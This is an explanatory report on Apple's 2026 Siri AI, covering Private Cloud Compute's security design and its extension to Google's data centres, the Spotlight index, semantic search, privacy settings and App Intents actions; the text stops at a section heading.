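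None of the published tests measured how often Siri AI finds the right email, chooses the right app action or invents an answer. Apple wrote that it evaluates every feature, but it released only a few results, and those came from versions still in development in June.

### The missing technical report

Apple promised a technical report "later this summer" with more details, including updated evaluations and benchmarks. It had published the equivalent 2025 report on 17 July (Apple, 2025), about five weeks after that year's conference. The 2026 report does not seem to have appeared by early December. In late October, Simon wrote that Apple had not published a model card either, the page where a developer usually lists a model's basic properties, for Core Advanced. Simon compiled an unofficial one from the measurements.

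Apple may be late, or it may no longer want to publish as much about models it builds with Google. The report would be the natural place to compare the models' benchmark scores with those of other companies' models, and to give the sizes of the server models and how much text each can take in. Until Apple publishes these details, the best evidence of its models' quality comes from people who have used Siri AI.

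## Private Cloud Compute and its extension to Google's data centres

Three of Apple's five models run on servers, which have to decrypt a request before a model can process it. Homomorphic encryption makes it possible to calculate with data that stays encrypted, but Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an early review by a security firm, explains that it doesn't yet scale to large language models.

With Private Cloud Compute (PCC), introduced in June 2024, Apple tries to ensure that only its published software handles a user's decrypted text, and only until the model has produced an answer.

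### The five requirements

Apple set itself five requirements in *Private Cloud Compute*, a blog post from that month. Each addresses a way data can leak from an ordinary cloud service.

1. Stateless computation. A PCC server, which Apple calls a node, may use personal data only to answer the request and must delete it afterwards. Someone who breaks into a node tomorrow should find nothing from today. Each restart also gives the node's storage a new random encryption key, so anything the software saved there by mistake becomes unreadable.
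2. Enforceable guarantees. The protection has to come from technology that Apple can analyse completely, without relying on outside equipment. In many services, a load balancer, the machine that spreads traffic over the servers, also decrypts it. An engineer who turns on detailed logging there to trace a fault can end up saving thousands of private requests. PCC's load balancers don't have the keys.
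3. No privileged runtime access. During an outage, engineers at most cloud companies can log in to a running server and see what is on it, and criminals try to steal their passwords for that reason. PCC nodes have no remote login and no general logging. Only specific measurements that Apple has approved in advance can leave a node.
4. Non-targetability. An attacker who controls one node must not be able to steer a chosen person's requests to it. To reach that person, the attacker should have to compromise the whole system, which Apple would be much more likely to notice.
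5. Verifiable transparency. Outside researchers must be able to inspect the software and confirm that the real servers run the same software. Otherwise a company could release an update that records requests, on purpose or by accident, and nobody outside would find out.

Apple built the original nodes around its own chips, with the same security hardware as an iPhone. To make tampering harder, it takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the case and arming a tamper switch. Several Apple teams check the server again when it reaches the data centre, and an outside observer monitors the process.

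### One request, from the phone to a node and back

The steps below come from Apple's description and *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, which reverse-engineered the software on iPhones and Macs to check whether it followed the published design.

1. In advance, the phone identifies itself to an Apple service and receives a long-lived token, which proves that the device may use PCC. The phone then exchanges this for a batch of one-time tokens.
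2. When the user asks for a hotel confirmation number from an old email, for example, software on the phone decides that the question needs a server. It puts together the prompt, the choice of model and some settings.
3. The phone asks for available nodes. The load balancer returns a small selection without knowing who is asking.
4. The phone checks each node's attestation, the cryptographic proof of which software the node is running.
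5. The phone encrypts the request so that only the nodes that passed can decrypt it, and attaches a one-time token. It sends everything through a relay run by another company. The relay handles the phone's internet address but can't decrypt the request. The node can decrypt the request but doesn't receive the address.
6. A gateway checks the one-time token. A node then decrypts the request, checks the long-lived token inside and runs the model.
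7. The node returns the answer and deletes the data.

For the attestation in step 4, the node calculates a hash of its software, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one character. Its security chip signs the hash with a private key that nobody can copy out of the chip. The phone looks for the hash in a public list called the transparency log. If the hash is missing, the phone sends nothing to that node. Apple can add entries to the log but can't remove them without being detected.

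Even with this check, users have to rely on Apple, because phones accept any software that Apple has approved and logged. Apple also gives itself up to 90 days to publish a version after logging it, so phones may accept it for weeks before outsiders can examine it. The log would keep a permanent record of any version that spied on users, which is a strong deterrent, but it couldn't stop Apple from releasing one.

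In step 1, Apple needs to issue tokens that it can later recognise as its own without being able to tell which phone received them. It uses RSA blind signatures, which work with remainders after division by a large number n. Apple publishes n and another number, e, and keeps a third, d, secret. The three are chosen so that raising a number to the power e, then raising the result to the power d, gives back the original number.

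To have a token m signed, the phone picks a random number r and sends

m × rᵉ mod n

where "mod n" means keeping only the remainder. Apple's service raises this to the power d, which gives mᵈ × r mod n. The phone divides out r and is left with mᵈ, a valid signature on a token the service never received in readable form.

Real keys have hundreds of digits, but n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7 are enough to show the method. If the token is 2 and r is 5, the phone sends 19 and the service returns 13. After dividing out r, the phone has the signature 29. The gateway can later confirm that 29³ leaves a remainder of 2, the token, when divided by 33, so the signature is genuine. But the service handled only 19 and 13, and can't connect either number with this token.

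The selection of nodes in step 3 limits the damage from a break-in. If Apple had 10,000 nodes, for example, and phones encrypted each request for 20 of them, an attacker who controlled one node could decrypt about 0.2% of requests and couldn't choose whose requests those were.

### The move to Google Cloud

In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres to run AFM 3 Cloud Pro, its model for complex reasoning and multi-step tasks. Until then, Apple had designed the chips, written the software and controlled the buildings. For Cloud Pro, Google controls the buildings, and the main chips come from Nvidia and Intel.

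Customers of an ordinary cloud rent virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical one. The cloud company's host software manages these machines and can normally read their memory, so a company administrator could in principle copy a request while a model is processing it. **Confidential computing** uses features built into the chips to block that access.

Intel's version, TDX (Trust Domain Extensions), works on the main processor and encrypts and isolates the memory of each protected virtual machine. But the language model runs mostly on a graphics processor (GPU), a separate chip with its own memory, so TDX alone would leave the data there exposed. Nvidia's version encrypts data as it moves between components and isolates the work on the GPU. It also lets other software verify that the GPU is genuine before sending it anything sensitive.

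Google's contribution includes its Titan chip, which helps verify the hardware and the software that starts each machine. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple also developed an open-source version of the host software for PCC. Researchers can therefore inspect a layer that cloud companies usually keep private.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes further protections in case any one of these parts fails. First, Apple requires at least two roots of trust, from independent manufacturers, for any component that could leak user data. A root of trust is the chip whose built-in key starts the chain of signatures in an attestation. Someone who extracted the key from one manufacturer's chip could forge only part of the attestation. This is particularly useful against a dishonest insider at Google, which makes the Titan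 chip and controls the building. Apple has not listed which chips serve as roots of trust for which components.

Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet. An attacker might buy a genuine server, study it in a laboratory and try to pass it off as a PCC node. Its chips could produce valid signatures, but the server would not be in the ledger.

Inside each node, Apple's software splits up the work so that an intruder gains as little as possible:

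- A separate process first reads the network data for each request. If a malicious request exploits a bug at this stage, the attacker is confined to that process and away from other users' data.
- The software that runs the model does serve many users, so the system replaces it with a fresh copy after a short time. An attacker who got in would soon have to start again.
- The keys stay in their own confidential virtual machine, which accepts no input from outside. Taking over the software that runs the model shouldn't be enough to copy them.

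The table compares who could read a request in an ordinary cloud with what prevents it in PCC.

| Who | Ordinary cloud | PCC in Apple's data centres | PCC in Google's data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers who run the AI service | Can log in to servers and read logs | No remote login, and only approved measurements leave | Same rules |
| Staff who manage load balancers | Can often decrypt and record traffic | Have no keys | Have no keys |
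| Administrators of the cloud company | Can read a virtual machine's memory through the host software | Apple is the operator, and its staff have no privileged access | Intel and Nvidia chips block access, and attestation covers the host software |
| Someone who tampers with a server | May copy data from it | Images of the parts, tamper switches and repeated checks | Hardware ledger and two roots of trust |

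### What could still go wrong

Apple did not have all of these protections ready in June. It wrote that PCC on Google Cloud would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during the summer preview. In the post, it didn't specify which protections were missing at first or when each would arrive. People who tested Siri AI that summer may therefore have had weaker protection than Apple described there, with no way of knowing how much weaker.

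Christoffel (2026) reported in *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* that Apple added the pop-up in early July for features that send data to Google Cloud. It asks for consent first and appears in both iOS 26 and iOS 27, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026). Users previously had less choice. In the tests for *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, even summarising an email could require a server. Devices selected either local models or PCC without telling the user, and there was no setting to use only local models.

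Confidential computing has a mixed reputation among security specialists. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a security practitioner's blog, complains that the list of known vulnerabilities grows every year, that the systems for checking attestations don't work at scale, and that the keys built into hardware can't be trusted indefinitely. The last problem is harder to fix than a software flaw because the company may have to replace the chip.

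Some of the known problems are side channels, which let an attacker infer things about protected data from, for example, how long an operation takes or which parts of memory it uses. Encrypting the memory doesn't necessarily hide these patterns, and an administrator who controls the host software is well placed to observe them.

Apple accepts much of this criticism. It wrote that it does not rely solely on confidential computing to stop side-channel attacks by people with privileged access. It also holds that it must publish and lock down all the software on the machine, including the host's. Unmitigated Risk supports the technology in principle and praises PCC for going further than earlier systems, particularly with its public log. These measures make an attack harder, but they can't rule out a new flaw in the chips. Nvidia's statement that "not even the system's builders" can look at users'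 data is therefore better read as a goal.

InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, who asked what happens if a government can demand something of Google that it couldn't demand of Apple. If the design works, Google has no readable requests to hand over. A government could order Google to modify the host software, but the attestation would then change and phones should refuse to use the machine. Tampering with the hardware would be harder to detect. InfoQ reported in July that the companies had not disclosed which Google Cloud regions were involved, so it is hard to say whose laws matter most.

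Sandhu also thought that Apple made the move because it needed Google's models and computing power, and then had to find a way to use them without ruining its reputation for privacy. Sandhu is probably right about the motive, but that has no bearing on whether the engineering works.

### What independent researchers found

Outside researchers can examine PCC more closely than most competing systems. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on building a similar service from ordinary cloud hardware, calls Apple's design the state of the art. It found Google's equivalent, Private AI Compute, difficult to verify because Google has published neither the source code nor the compiled programs. Anthropic had published only a high-level description of its approach.

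Apple provides the compiled programs for its own nodes, the source code of some important parts, and a Virtual Research Environment, which runs the node software on a Mac. It also pays for reports of flaws, with rewards of $50,000 to $1 million, according to SecurityWeek. But researchers can't compile the source code into exactly the programs Apple ships, so they still have to reverse-engineer those programs to see what they do.

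*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* did this for the software on users' devices. Its main finding is that iPhones and Macs use the published protocol. The researchers also found no sign that answers depended on earlier requests, as they might if a node kept those requests. This is only weak evidence that nodes delete requests, because a node could store them without using them in later answers.

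They also found a weakness in the tokens. Each one-time token contains a number calculated from the long-lived token and a random value called a salt:

number = SHA-256(long-lived token, salt)

Because SHA-256 is a standard hash function, anyone who has both tokens and the salt can repeat the calculation and confirm that the tokens belong together. An attacker who compromised a node could use this to link several requests to the same device, but could not identify its owner unless the requests themselves revealed it, as private emails easily could. Apple reduces the risk by giving all three pieces only to the node that handles the request.

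According to Apple's documentation, the link exists so that the server can check that a phone's two tokens match. But when the researchers replaced a Mac's tokens with those from another Mac, PCC still answered, even when they swapped only one of the two kinds. The design therefore slightly reduced privacy to allow a check that Apple's servers apparently weren't making.

Missing checks also let the researchers use a one-time token between two and five times, and nodes accepted long-lived tokens with a blank signature. These faults mostly weaken Apple's defences against overuse of the service and don't expose anyone's emails. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation, but didn't change the protocol or the checks.

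A more serious flaw became public in July 2026. Drinor Selmanaj, the founder of the security company Sentry, had found it (Amir, *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*, 2026). The flaw was in the program that prepares a node as it starts up. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Sentry, 2026) explains that an attacker who supplied the node's configuration could write files with full administrator rights and redirect operational data from the node to their own server. The need to supply the configuration probably limits the danger to insiders or someone who had already broken into Apple's systems, but PCC is supposed to withstand such people as well.

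Selmanaj worked in Apple's research environment, so the test involved no real users' requests. The discovery counts in favour of Apple's openness, because an outsider found the flaw with tools that Apple provides. It also shows the limit of attestation, which lets a phone check that a node runs Apple's published software but not that the software is free of mistakes.

Apple also commissions independent audits and updates the resulting SOC 3 reports every quarter. They cover how Apple sets up and monitors PCC nodes and protects the information on them. Apple states that the reports provide no assurance about its AI services. The latest report listed in July 2026 covered the year to 30 April, which ended before Apple announced the extension to Google Cloud.

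### What Apple has published about the Google extension

Apple gave more detail at the Confidential Computing Summit in San Francisco in late June. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports a talk by Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, who proposed four levels of security for cloud AI:

| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 0 | Mostly policies and promises, as in traditional cloud AI |
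| 1 | Sealed-off systems that auditors can check, with verified start-up and tamper-resistant logs |
| 2 | Public verification, anonymous access and protection against targeting individual users |
| 3 | Defences against advanced side-channel attacks and tampering in the supply chain, with as little trust as possible in the cloud company |

The scale helpfully separates claims that companies often group under the word "private". But Apple created it, and the top level closely resembles the system Apple had just built. An outside assessor might have given more weight to other criteria, such as how quickly a company publishes its software.

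Apple promised to publish all the programs for the Google-hosted nodes and to give researchers tools and access to live nodes in a research mode. It said an updated PCC Security Guide and details of the research programme would follow later in the year.

*Apple Private Cloud Compute Security Guide*, a page on the document-tracking service ConductAtlas, has a version of the guide from 14 August and recorded no changes up to its last successful capture on 21 October. The contents list copied there has no topic that names Google Cloud, Intel or Nvidia, though individual chapters may mention them. Five weeks after the release of Siri AI, researchers still seemed to lack a full technical description of the Google-hosted system. The token tests, Selmanaj's discovery and the audits available by July had all concerned Apple's own servers.

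The guide shows how assistants that carry out several steps are changing PCC. Under a strictly stateless design, the phone has to resend the earlier conversation with every follow-up question. The guide now lists a "Multi-Turn Agent" that works over a lasting connection "with bounded cross-request state", so PCC keeps some information from one request to the next. In 2024, Apple wrote that no user data would remain in any form after the response. The two statements are consistent if Apple treats a whole connection as a single request, but that would be a weaker promise than the original.

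An agent may also need tools that run on several nodes. The guide describes "transitive trust", in which one node checks another's attestation on behalf of the phone. The phone no longer has to inspect every machine that handles the data, so it depends on the first node to check the others correctly.

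## Personal context and onscreen awareness: how they work, measured against the 2024 promises

In June 2024, Apple promised Siri two abilities called personal context and onscreen awareness. Personal context means finding the right email, message or photo, and onscreen awareness means working out what the user means by "this" or "there". Software on the phone has to do both before any personal data leaves the phone, after which Private Cloud Compute (PCC) protects it.

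### How content gets into the Spotlight index

Siri AI looks for personal facts in the Spotlight index, a searchable catalogue each device builds of its own content. MacRumors says it includes emails, text messages, files, photos and notes. Apple rebuilt the index for the 2026 systems. In Apple's *Keynote* (2026), Stacey Ford said the device indexes its existing content after the update, then adds new items almost immediately. Someone who asks about an old email within hours of updating may therefore get a worse answer than they would a week later.

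Other companies' developers have to write code to add their apps' content. Apple's *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas*, a WWDC session for developers, explains how:

1. The developer describes each kind of item in the app as an entity, with an identifier and the properties that matter. In a messaging app, the entities are contacts, conversations and messages.
2. The developer matches each entity to a schema, which is Apple's ready-made description of a common kind of thing, such as a message or a document. Siri AI can then treat a message in any app as a message.
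3. The developer marks the properties that people should be able to search, such as the body of a message.
4. The app adds its items to the index and keeps them up to date. If it forgets to remove a cancelled booking, Siri AI may still find it.

Matthew Cassinelli's *How To Register Relevant Content From Your App With the System*, which reproduces another Apple session, calls this index the primary way for Siri to retrieve an app's content. Apps can also record what people do in them. For example, if someone often messages Anna in one app, Siri AI may choose that app the next time they ask to message her. Apple told developers that the system keeps these records in a temporary transcript and may ignore an app that supplies too many.

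### Searching by meaning

Semantic search finds items by their meaning, including ones a keyword search would miss because they don't contain the words in the query. In Apple's example, a user asks for messages "about movies" and gets those that mention film titles.

Apple has not published the details of the new index, but systems of this kind usually rely on **embeddings**. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model calculates from a piece of text. During training, the model learns to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. To compare a request a with an email b, the software can then calculate their cosine similarity:

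cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

To get a · b, it multiplies each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adds up the products. If each list is treated as an arrow in space, |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. The final score is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have nothing in common. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to illustrate this.

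| Text | Embedding | Similarity to the request | Contains "hotel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request: "the hotel I booked in Lisbon" | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | – | Yes |
| Email: "Your stay at Casa do Rio is confirmed" | (0.9, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.97 | No |
| Email: "Hotel workers in Lisbon plan a strike" | (0.2, 0.5, 0.8) | 0.48 | Yes |

A keyword search for "hotel" would return the news about the strike and miss the booking. The search by meaning ranks the booking first.

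Semantic search is less good at exact details. The confirmations for last year's stay and this year's differ only in their dates, so they mean almost the same thing and will have almost equal similarity scores.

Apple's *LLM search using Core Spotlight* (2026) describes a tool that deals with this by combining search by meaning with filters for dates, people and places. When a language model needs to search, it writes a query. Spotlight runs the query and returns a description of the results, and the model either answers or searches again. The tool is for developers to use in their own apps, but Siri AI probably works in much the same way.

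The tool can also do arithmetic for the model. In the session's example, a user of a hiking app asks how many trails they have hiked this year and how many miles they averaged each month. The model can have Spotlight count the hikes and calculate the averages, which is faster and less prone to mistakes than reading every entry and keeping a tally itself.

The index stores some text, including the body of an item, in a compact form that software can search but cannot turn back into readable words. For a question like the one about the hotel, Spotlight can find the right entry, but the app has to supply the original text before a model can read the confirmation number.

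### When an app does not add its content

Indexing does not suit every app. A streaming service, for example, may offer millions of songs stored on its servers rather than on the phone. The developer can instead let Siri AI pass the user's words to the app, which does its own search. Apple warned developers that they then lose the understanding of meaning that indexing provides. If the app's search only compares names, a request for "something calm for the evening" will probably fail.

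If a developer does none of this, Siri AI can't search the app's content, though it can still read text on the screen.

Even indexing an app's content may not be enough for Siri AI to answer questions about it. During the June beta, a developer described this problem with an app for the Ohio State campus in *IndexedEntities and Siri AI*, a discussion on Apple's forum. Spotlight found the app's entries for buildings and accessible entrances, but Siri AI searched the web instead. An Apple engineer replied that Siri "cannot spontaneously read the properties" of such an entry to answer a question unless the developer builds an action for that exact question.

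That seems to conflict with Apple's session, in which Siri could search indexed content, reason about it and answer questions from it. Schemas may explain the difference. The session's examples were messages and meetings, which have schemas, and Apple said in the more advanced session that search by meaning depends on an app's category. Apple seems to have no schema for a campus building. Apps about unusual subjects may therefore gain little from indexing until Apple adds more categories.

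### How the orchestrator chooses

A request may need the index, the web, the contents of the screen or an action in an app, and often needs several of these. Apple calls the software that brings them together the system orchestrator. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes it as a layer that coordinates data between the index, the screen and the tools that carry out actions. According to Apple, the orchestrator also draws on the App Toolbox, a separate component that identifies which features of the installed apps could help with a request. VKTR's *Apple pushes AI deeper into the OS at WWDC 2026* took the design as a sign that Apple was moving towards an assistant that works through tasks by itself.

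Apple hasn't published the rules the orchestrator follows. The clearest account is in the 26 October 2026 version of its Siri privacy notice, where Apple writes that a request may stay on the device or go to PCC. If it goes to PCC, software there analyses it to decide whether answering it requires processing on the device, current information from the web or information from the user's apps.

So a server may determine how to answer a question even when all the relevant data is on the phone. This is compatible with Apple's statement in June that the index and the App Toolbox "work entirely on device". The server can determine that the request needs a hotel booking, and the phone can then search for the booking without uploading the index.

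The table summarises what may leave the device, based on Apple's privacy notices.

| Data | Where it may go | What Apple keeps |
|---|---|---|
| The Spotlight index | Nowhere | Nothing |
| The request, and any emails or messages the model needs | PCC | Nothing after the answer |
| All or part of a request that needs the web | Apple's search service | The query, without a link to the user's account |
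| The type of request, whether it succeeded, and the approximate location if the user allows it | Apple | For up to two years, under a random identifier |
| Names and relationships of contacts, people's names in Photos, names of reminder lists and installed apps | Apple | Held under a random identifier, to help Siri recognise what the user says |

In its Apple Intelligence notice, dated the day of the release, Apple writes that the system is designed to identify the data a model needs, but doesn't say how much data that usually is. For the hotel question, it could be one email or the ten best matches.

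The third row matters most for Apple's claims. In June, Federighi told journalists that requests are never stored. But Apple stores web searches made through Siri and uses them to improve its products, unless the user turns this off. If someone asks which wine goes with the dish Anna is bringing to dinner, Siri may need both a private message and a web search to answer. Apple writes in its search notice that "your request or a subset of it" may go to the company, but does not explain how the software chooses the subset. If the software chooses badly, Apple receives Anna's name along with the question about wine and her dish.

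Users can check some of this by using the Apple Intelligence Report, in the privacy settings, to export a file of the requests their device sent to PCC.

### What is on the screen

Apps can describe their screens to Siri AI in the same terms they use for the index. When an app displays a message, it attaches the identifier of the matching entity. If the user then says, "Forward the last one", Siri AI has the message and its position in the list, so it doesn't need to infer them from an image of the screen.

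Developers use one kind of label for a screen about a single thing, such as an open document, and another for a screen with several items. For long lists, the system fetches identifiers only as it needs them, which also lets it find items that the user has selected and scrolled out of view. If the app takes too long to describe its items, Siri may play the wrong song or ask the user to clarify.

The same labels work without a display. The user can say "Reply" when AirPods read out a message, or "Play the live version" while a song is playing.

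If an app provides no labels, Siri still gets the text on the screen, but only what is "in the pixels", as an Apple engineer put it. In the engineer's example of a music app, Siri couldn't play any of the listed songs, and it might not be able to name the artist because the name wasn't visible.

Visual Intelligence, Apple's name for features that answer questions about images, works from camera pictures or screenshots. According to YugaTech, it can also suggest calendar events from a schedule on a Mac's screen, and on Vision Pro it uses personal context as well.

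In practice, the boundary with onscreen awareness is unclear. MacRumors' *Hands-On With iOS 27's Siri AI* (2026) gives the example of asking where a picture on Instagram was taken. An identifier for the post might supply its location tag, but without an identifier, Siri AI has to infer the location from the picture. Siri AI can use images from any app, but identifiers are more precise and give it something to act on.

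Some image lookups use private information retrieval, a method that lets the phone retrieve a database entry without revealing to the server which one. In a simple version, the phone sends one encrypted number per entry, which is 1 for the entry being looked up and 0 for every other. The server multiplies each entry by its number and adds up the results without decrypting anything. The total is the requested entry, still encrypted, and only the phone can decrypt it.

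Google's image search doesn't offer the same protection. If the user taps its button in the camera, the picture is sent to Google and Google's privacy policies apply to it, though Apple hides the phone's IP address.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user and their friend Tom are staying at a hotel in Lisbon. Tom texts, "At reception. They want our booking number." The user has this message open and asks Siri AI, "What number does he need?" The answer is in a confirmation email from January. Apple has not published a record of a real request, so the order of the steps below is partly an inference.

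1. The Messages app supplies the open conversation and its latest message as entities. "He" now refers to Tom, and the number is a booking number.
2. The phone sends the question and the text of the message to PCC. Software there decides that the answer is in the user's apps and not on the web.
3. A model writes a search: emails that confirm a hotel booking, for a stay that includes today. Tom didn't write "hotel", but "reception" and "booking" make it a reasonable guess.
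4. Spotlight runs the search on the phone. It finds confirmations from January and from last year's trip, and the dates rule out the older one.
5. The Mail app supplies the readable text of the January email, and the phone passes it to the model.
6. The model copies the booking number into its answer.

The user can now say, "Send it to him", and Siri AI already has both the number and the recipient.

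Each step can go wrong. If the January booking is only in a travel app that doesn't index its content, Spotlight finds only last year's email. A good model would then answer that it can't find a current booking, but a worse one would give Tom last year's number, and he wouldn't learn it was wrong until he reached the desk.

### The eight promises, two years later

In the 2026 keynote, the demonstration most like the 2024 one with the flight and the lunch plan involved planning a party for a World Cup match. Scientific American reports that the presenter asked for the tournament schedule and then for help planning the party. Siri found the schedule on the web, suggested dishes from the two countries, found a mention of coconut cookies in the user's messages and drafted an invitation for a group chat.

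The table compares the eight promises with what Apple showed in June 2026 and what it released in September. The information about the released version comes mainly from Apple's documents, including its product page, so "Kept" means that the ability exists, not that it works every time.

| Promise of June 2024 | June 2026 | Released version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find an item from a vague memory | Found a podcast that an employee's sister had recommended (Tom's Guide) | Finds content across apps, including photos and facts in emails (MacRumors) | Kept |
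| 2. Combine a personal fact with live information | Combined the World Cup schedule with a private message (Scientific American) | Can use web and app data (Apple) | Kept in part, with no flight tracking announced |
| 3. Keep using personal facts as the conversation goes on | Gathered potluck dishes from texts, then suggested drinks to go with them (Rockwell's demonstration) | Holds back-and-forth conversations (Apple) | Kept |
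| 4. Read a number from a photo and type it into a form | Photo search and questions about images, but no form-filling (Apple) | Finds a photo from years ago (Apple) | Kept in part |
| 5. Act on what is on the screen | Suggested dishes after a text about a potluck, then added a recipe to Notes (Apple) | Takes action through Visual Intelligence on a Mac (Apple) | Kept |
| 6. Take hundreds of new actions inside apps | Drafting emails and editing photos (Apple) | Composes, edits and sends messages (Apple), with many more actions still in testing in December (MacDailyNews) | Kept in part |
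| 7. Carry something from one app to another | Used web results and a message in an invitation for a group chat (Scientific American) | Apps can pass items to each other if developers add support (Apple) | Kept |
| 8. Do such things in other companies' apps | Demonstrated with a sample messaging app (Apple) | Works with other apps, which users can exclude (Apple) | Kept in part, because it depends on developers and on Apple's schemas |

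Apple therefore kept half of the promises and partly kept the rest. The clearest omission is typing a driver's licence number from a photo into a form. Siri AI can search photos and answer questions about images, but Apple didn't mention form filling of this kind in its June press release. This was one of the requests that reportedly failed on Federighi's phone in 2025, so it may still be too unreliable to advertise.

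The table also shows that Apple's emphasis shifted from acting on what is on the screen, such as saving an address, in the 2024 examples to understanding it in many of the 2026 ones. BGR's *5 Siri AI Features That Will Change How You Use Your iPhone*, based on using the software, suggests asking what someone meant by a message or which part of an article deserves attention. Language models are well suited to these requests, and a poor answer does less damage than saving an address under the wrong contact.

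MacRumors' *Siri in iOS 27* (2026) predicted just before WWDC that Apple would go beyond its 2024 demonstrations, and Apple did. Siri can now answer open-ended questions from the web, show past conversations in an app, answer questions about what the camera sees, and write drafts in the style the user normally uses with a particular person. None of the eight 2024 promises covered these additions, which may be more useful to many people than the features Apple delivered late.

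### What users can exclude

The broadest choice is not to turn on Siri AI. Requests to Siri then don't go to PCC, but the user loses the new abilities. People who do turn it on can limit its access in several ways:

- Apps. In the Siri settings, users can add an app to a list called Excluded Apps. Siri then can't use the app's information to personalise its responses, use its data for suggestions in other apps or take actions in it. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* also describes a switch called "Learn from this App", for suggestions based on how the user uses each app.
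- Web searches. Turning off "Help Apple Improve Search" stops Apple from storing them, with one exception. If the user has also agreed to help improve Siri, Apple still stores searches made through Siri.
- Images. A setting called Highlight to Search automatically searches the web for anything the user highlights in the camera or a screenshot. The guide describes it as optional.
- Location. Users can turn off location access for Siri separately from other apps.
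- Past conversations. The Siri app keeps them forever unless the user chooses one year or 30 days, according to Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts*.

Tom's Guide warns that a permanent history builds a detailed record of someone's habits in the cloud. Apple encrypts the synced history end to end and can't read it, which removes much of that risk. But anyone with the user's unlocked phone can still open it, so a 30-day limit makes sense for people who ask about their health or relationships.

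These app settings let a user exclude a whole banking app, but Apple describes no setting for excluding a single conversation or folder. In a June forum post, *Spotlight semantic index & entity schemas*, a developer asked how to keep sensitive items or fields out of Siri's reach. Developers can choose not to index such items, but users have to rely on each developer to do so.

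## Actions in apps: how Siri AI operates Apple's and other companies' software

To forward a message or move a calendar event it has found, Siri AI uses App Intents, the framework in which developers declare what their apps can do. Siri AI can't run an action that no developer has declared, so its usefulness depends heavily on which apps the user has installed.

### How a developer declares an action

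An app intent is a piece of an app's code with a structured description that names the action and lists its inputs, some of them optional. An input can be a simple value, such as a time, or one of the app's entities, such as a particular message. When the system runs the intent, the app's code receives the inputs, performs the action and usually returns the new or changed item.

With that alone, the action can appear in Spotlight, widgets and Shortcuts, Apple's app for building automations. Apple told developers that the action also has to follow a schema for Siri AI to run it from an ordinary sentence. The schema for sending a message, for example, specifies a recipient and content, so Siri AI can ask for whichever one the user leaves out. Developers don't have to list the phrases people might say, because Siri AI handles the language itself.

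Developers have to adopt some schemas together. In Apple's demonstration, a messaging app that could send messages through Siri but not draft them failed to build in Xcode, Apple's software for making apps. Siri AI may need a draft when it has to check a message with the user before sending it.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer makes Bandstand, an invented calendar app for amateur musicians. In words, the declaration might look like this:

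- Item: an event, with a title, a start time, a place and a list of people.
- Action: change an event. It requires the event and accepts a new title, time or place.
- Result: the changed event.
- Ownership: whether the event is private or shared with others.

The developer connects the action to the code Bandstand already runs when someone edits an event by hand. A user then says, "Move Friday's rehearsal to seven and let Priya know."

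1. The App Toolbox picks out actions that could help, here changing an event in Bandstand and sending a message in Messages.
2. The model starts with the event. Siri AI looks for "Friday's rehearsal" and finds one match. If there were two, it would ask which one the user meant.
3. The model fills in the inputs. The rehearsal was at six in the evening, so "seven" most likely means 19:00.
4. The system assesses the risk of the change. Other people share this event, so Siri AI asks the user to confirm.
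5. Bandstand's code moves the event and returns the new version. The app doesn't have to open.
6. Bandstand supplies Priya's details in a standard format for people, which Messages can match to a contact. The model writes "Friday's rehearsal is now at 7" and runs the send action, perhaps after another confirmation.

If the last step fails, the rehearsal will already have moved, so Siri AI needs to tell the user which part of the request it completed.

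Some of this sequence is an inference, because Apple has not documented in detail how Siri AI chains several actions for one request. A developer asked about this in the June 2026 forum post *App Intents*.

The first step matters because a model can't consider every action on a phone at once. Apple (2026) said in a question-and-answer session that the models it offers developers take in about 4,000 tokens on the device and 32,000 on Private Cloud Compute. If each action's description took 100 tokens, 300 actions would nearly fill the larger model's input before the user's request was added.

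Bandstand and Messages never communicate directly in this example. Apple's engineers said that apps can't run each other's actions, and that everything goes through the orchestrator for privacy and safety. In another session, machine-transcribed in WWDC Index's *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026), they said that Siri gives an app only the data the request needs. Messages would therefore receive the new time but not the rest of the user's calendar.

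### Agents that use the screen

Some AI agents operate software the way a person does. The model receives a screenshot and chooses where to click or what to type. Other software carries out that step and takes a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. Anthropic released a feature like this for developers in October 2024.

Such an agent can use an app even if the developer has done nothing to support it. But moving the rehearsal might take ten taps, and if the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, it completes the whole task about 82% of the time. A declared action replaces those taps with one command to the app's own code. The model can still choose the wrong event, but it won't fail because the developer moved a button.

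An agent that uses the screen can press buttons that delete files or spend money, and it has to recognise the danger from the screen image. Apple knows what kind of action each schema describes, so it can assign each one a risk level in advance.

ArcTouch, an app agency, describes Google's approach on Android as looser, with developers explaining in natural language what an app can do. At the June session, a developer asked why Apple hadn't chosen a similarly flexible approach. The engineers said Apple had deliberately given up flexibility and used fixed schemas for consistency and privacy. Their answer is fairly convincing on safety, because free descriptions would require Apple to rely on each developer to describe an action's dangers accurately. However, many apps don't fit the fixed schemas.

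### Which apps can take part

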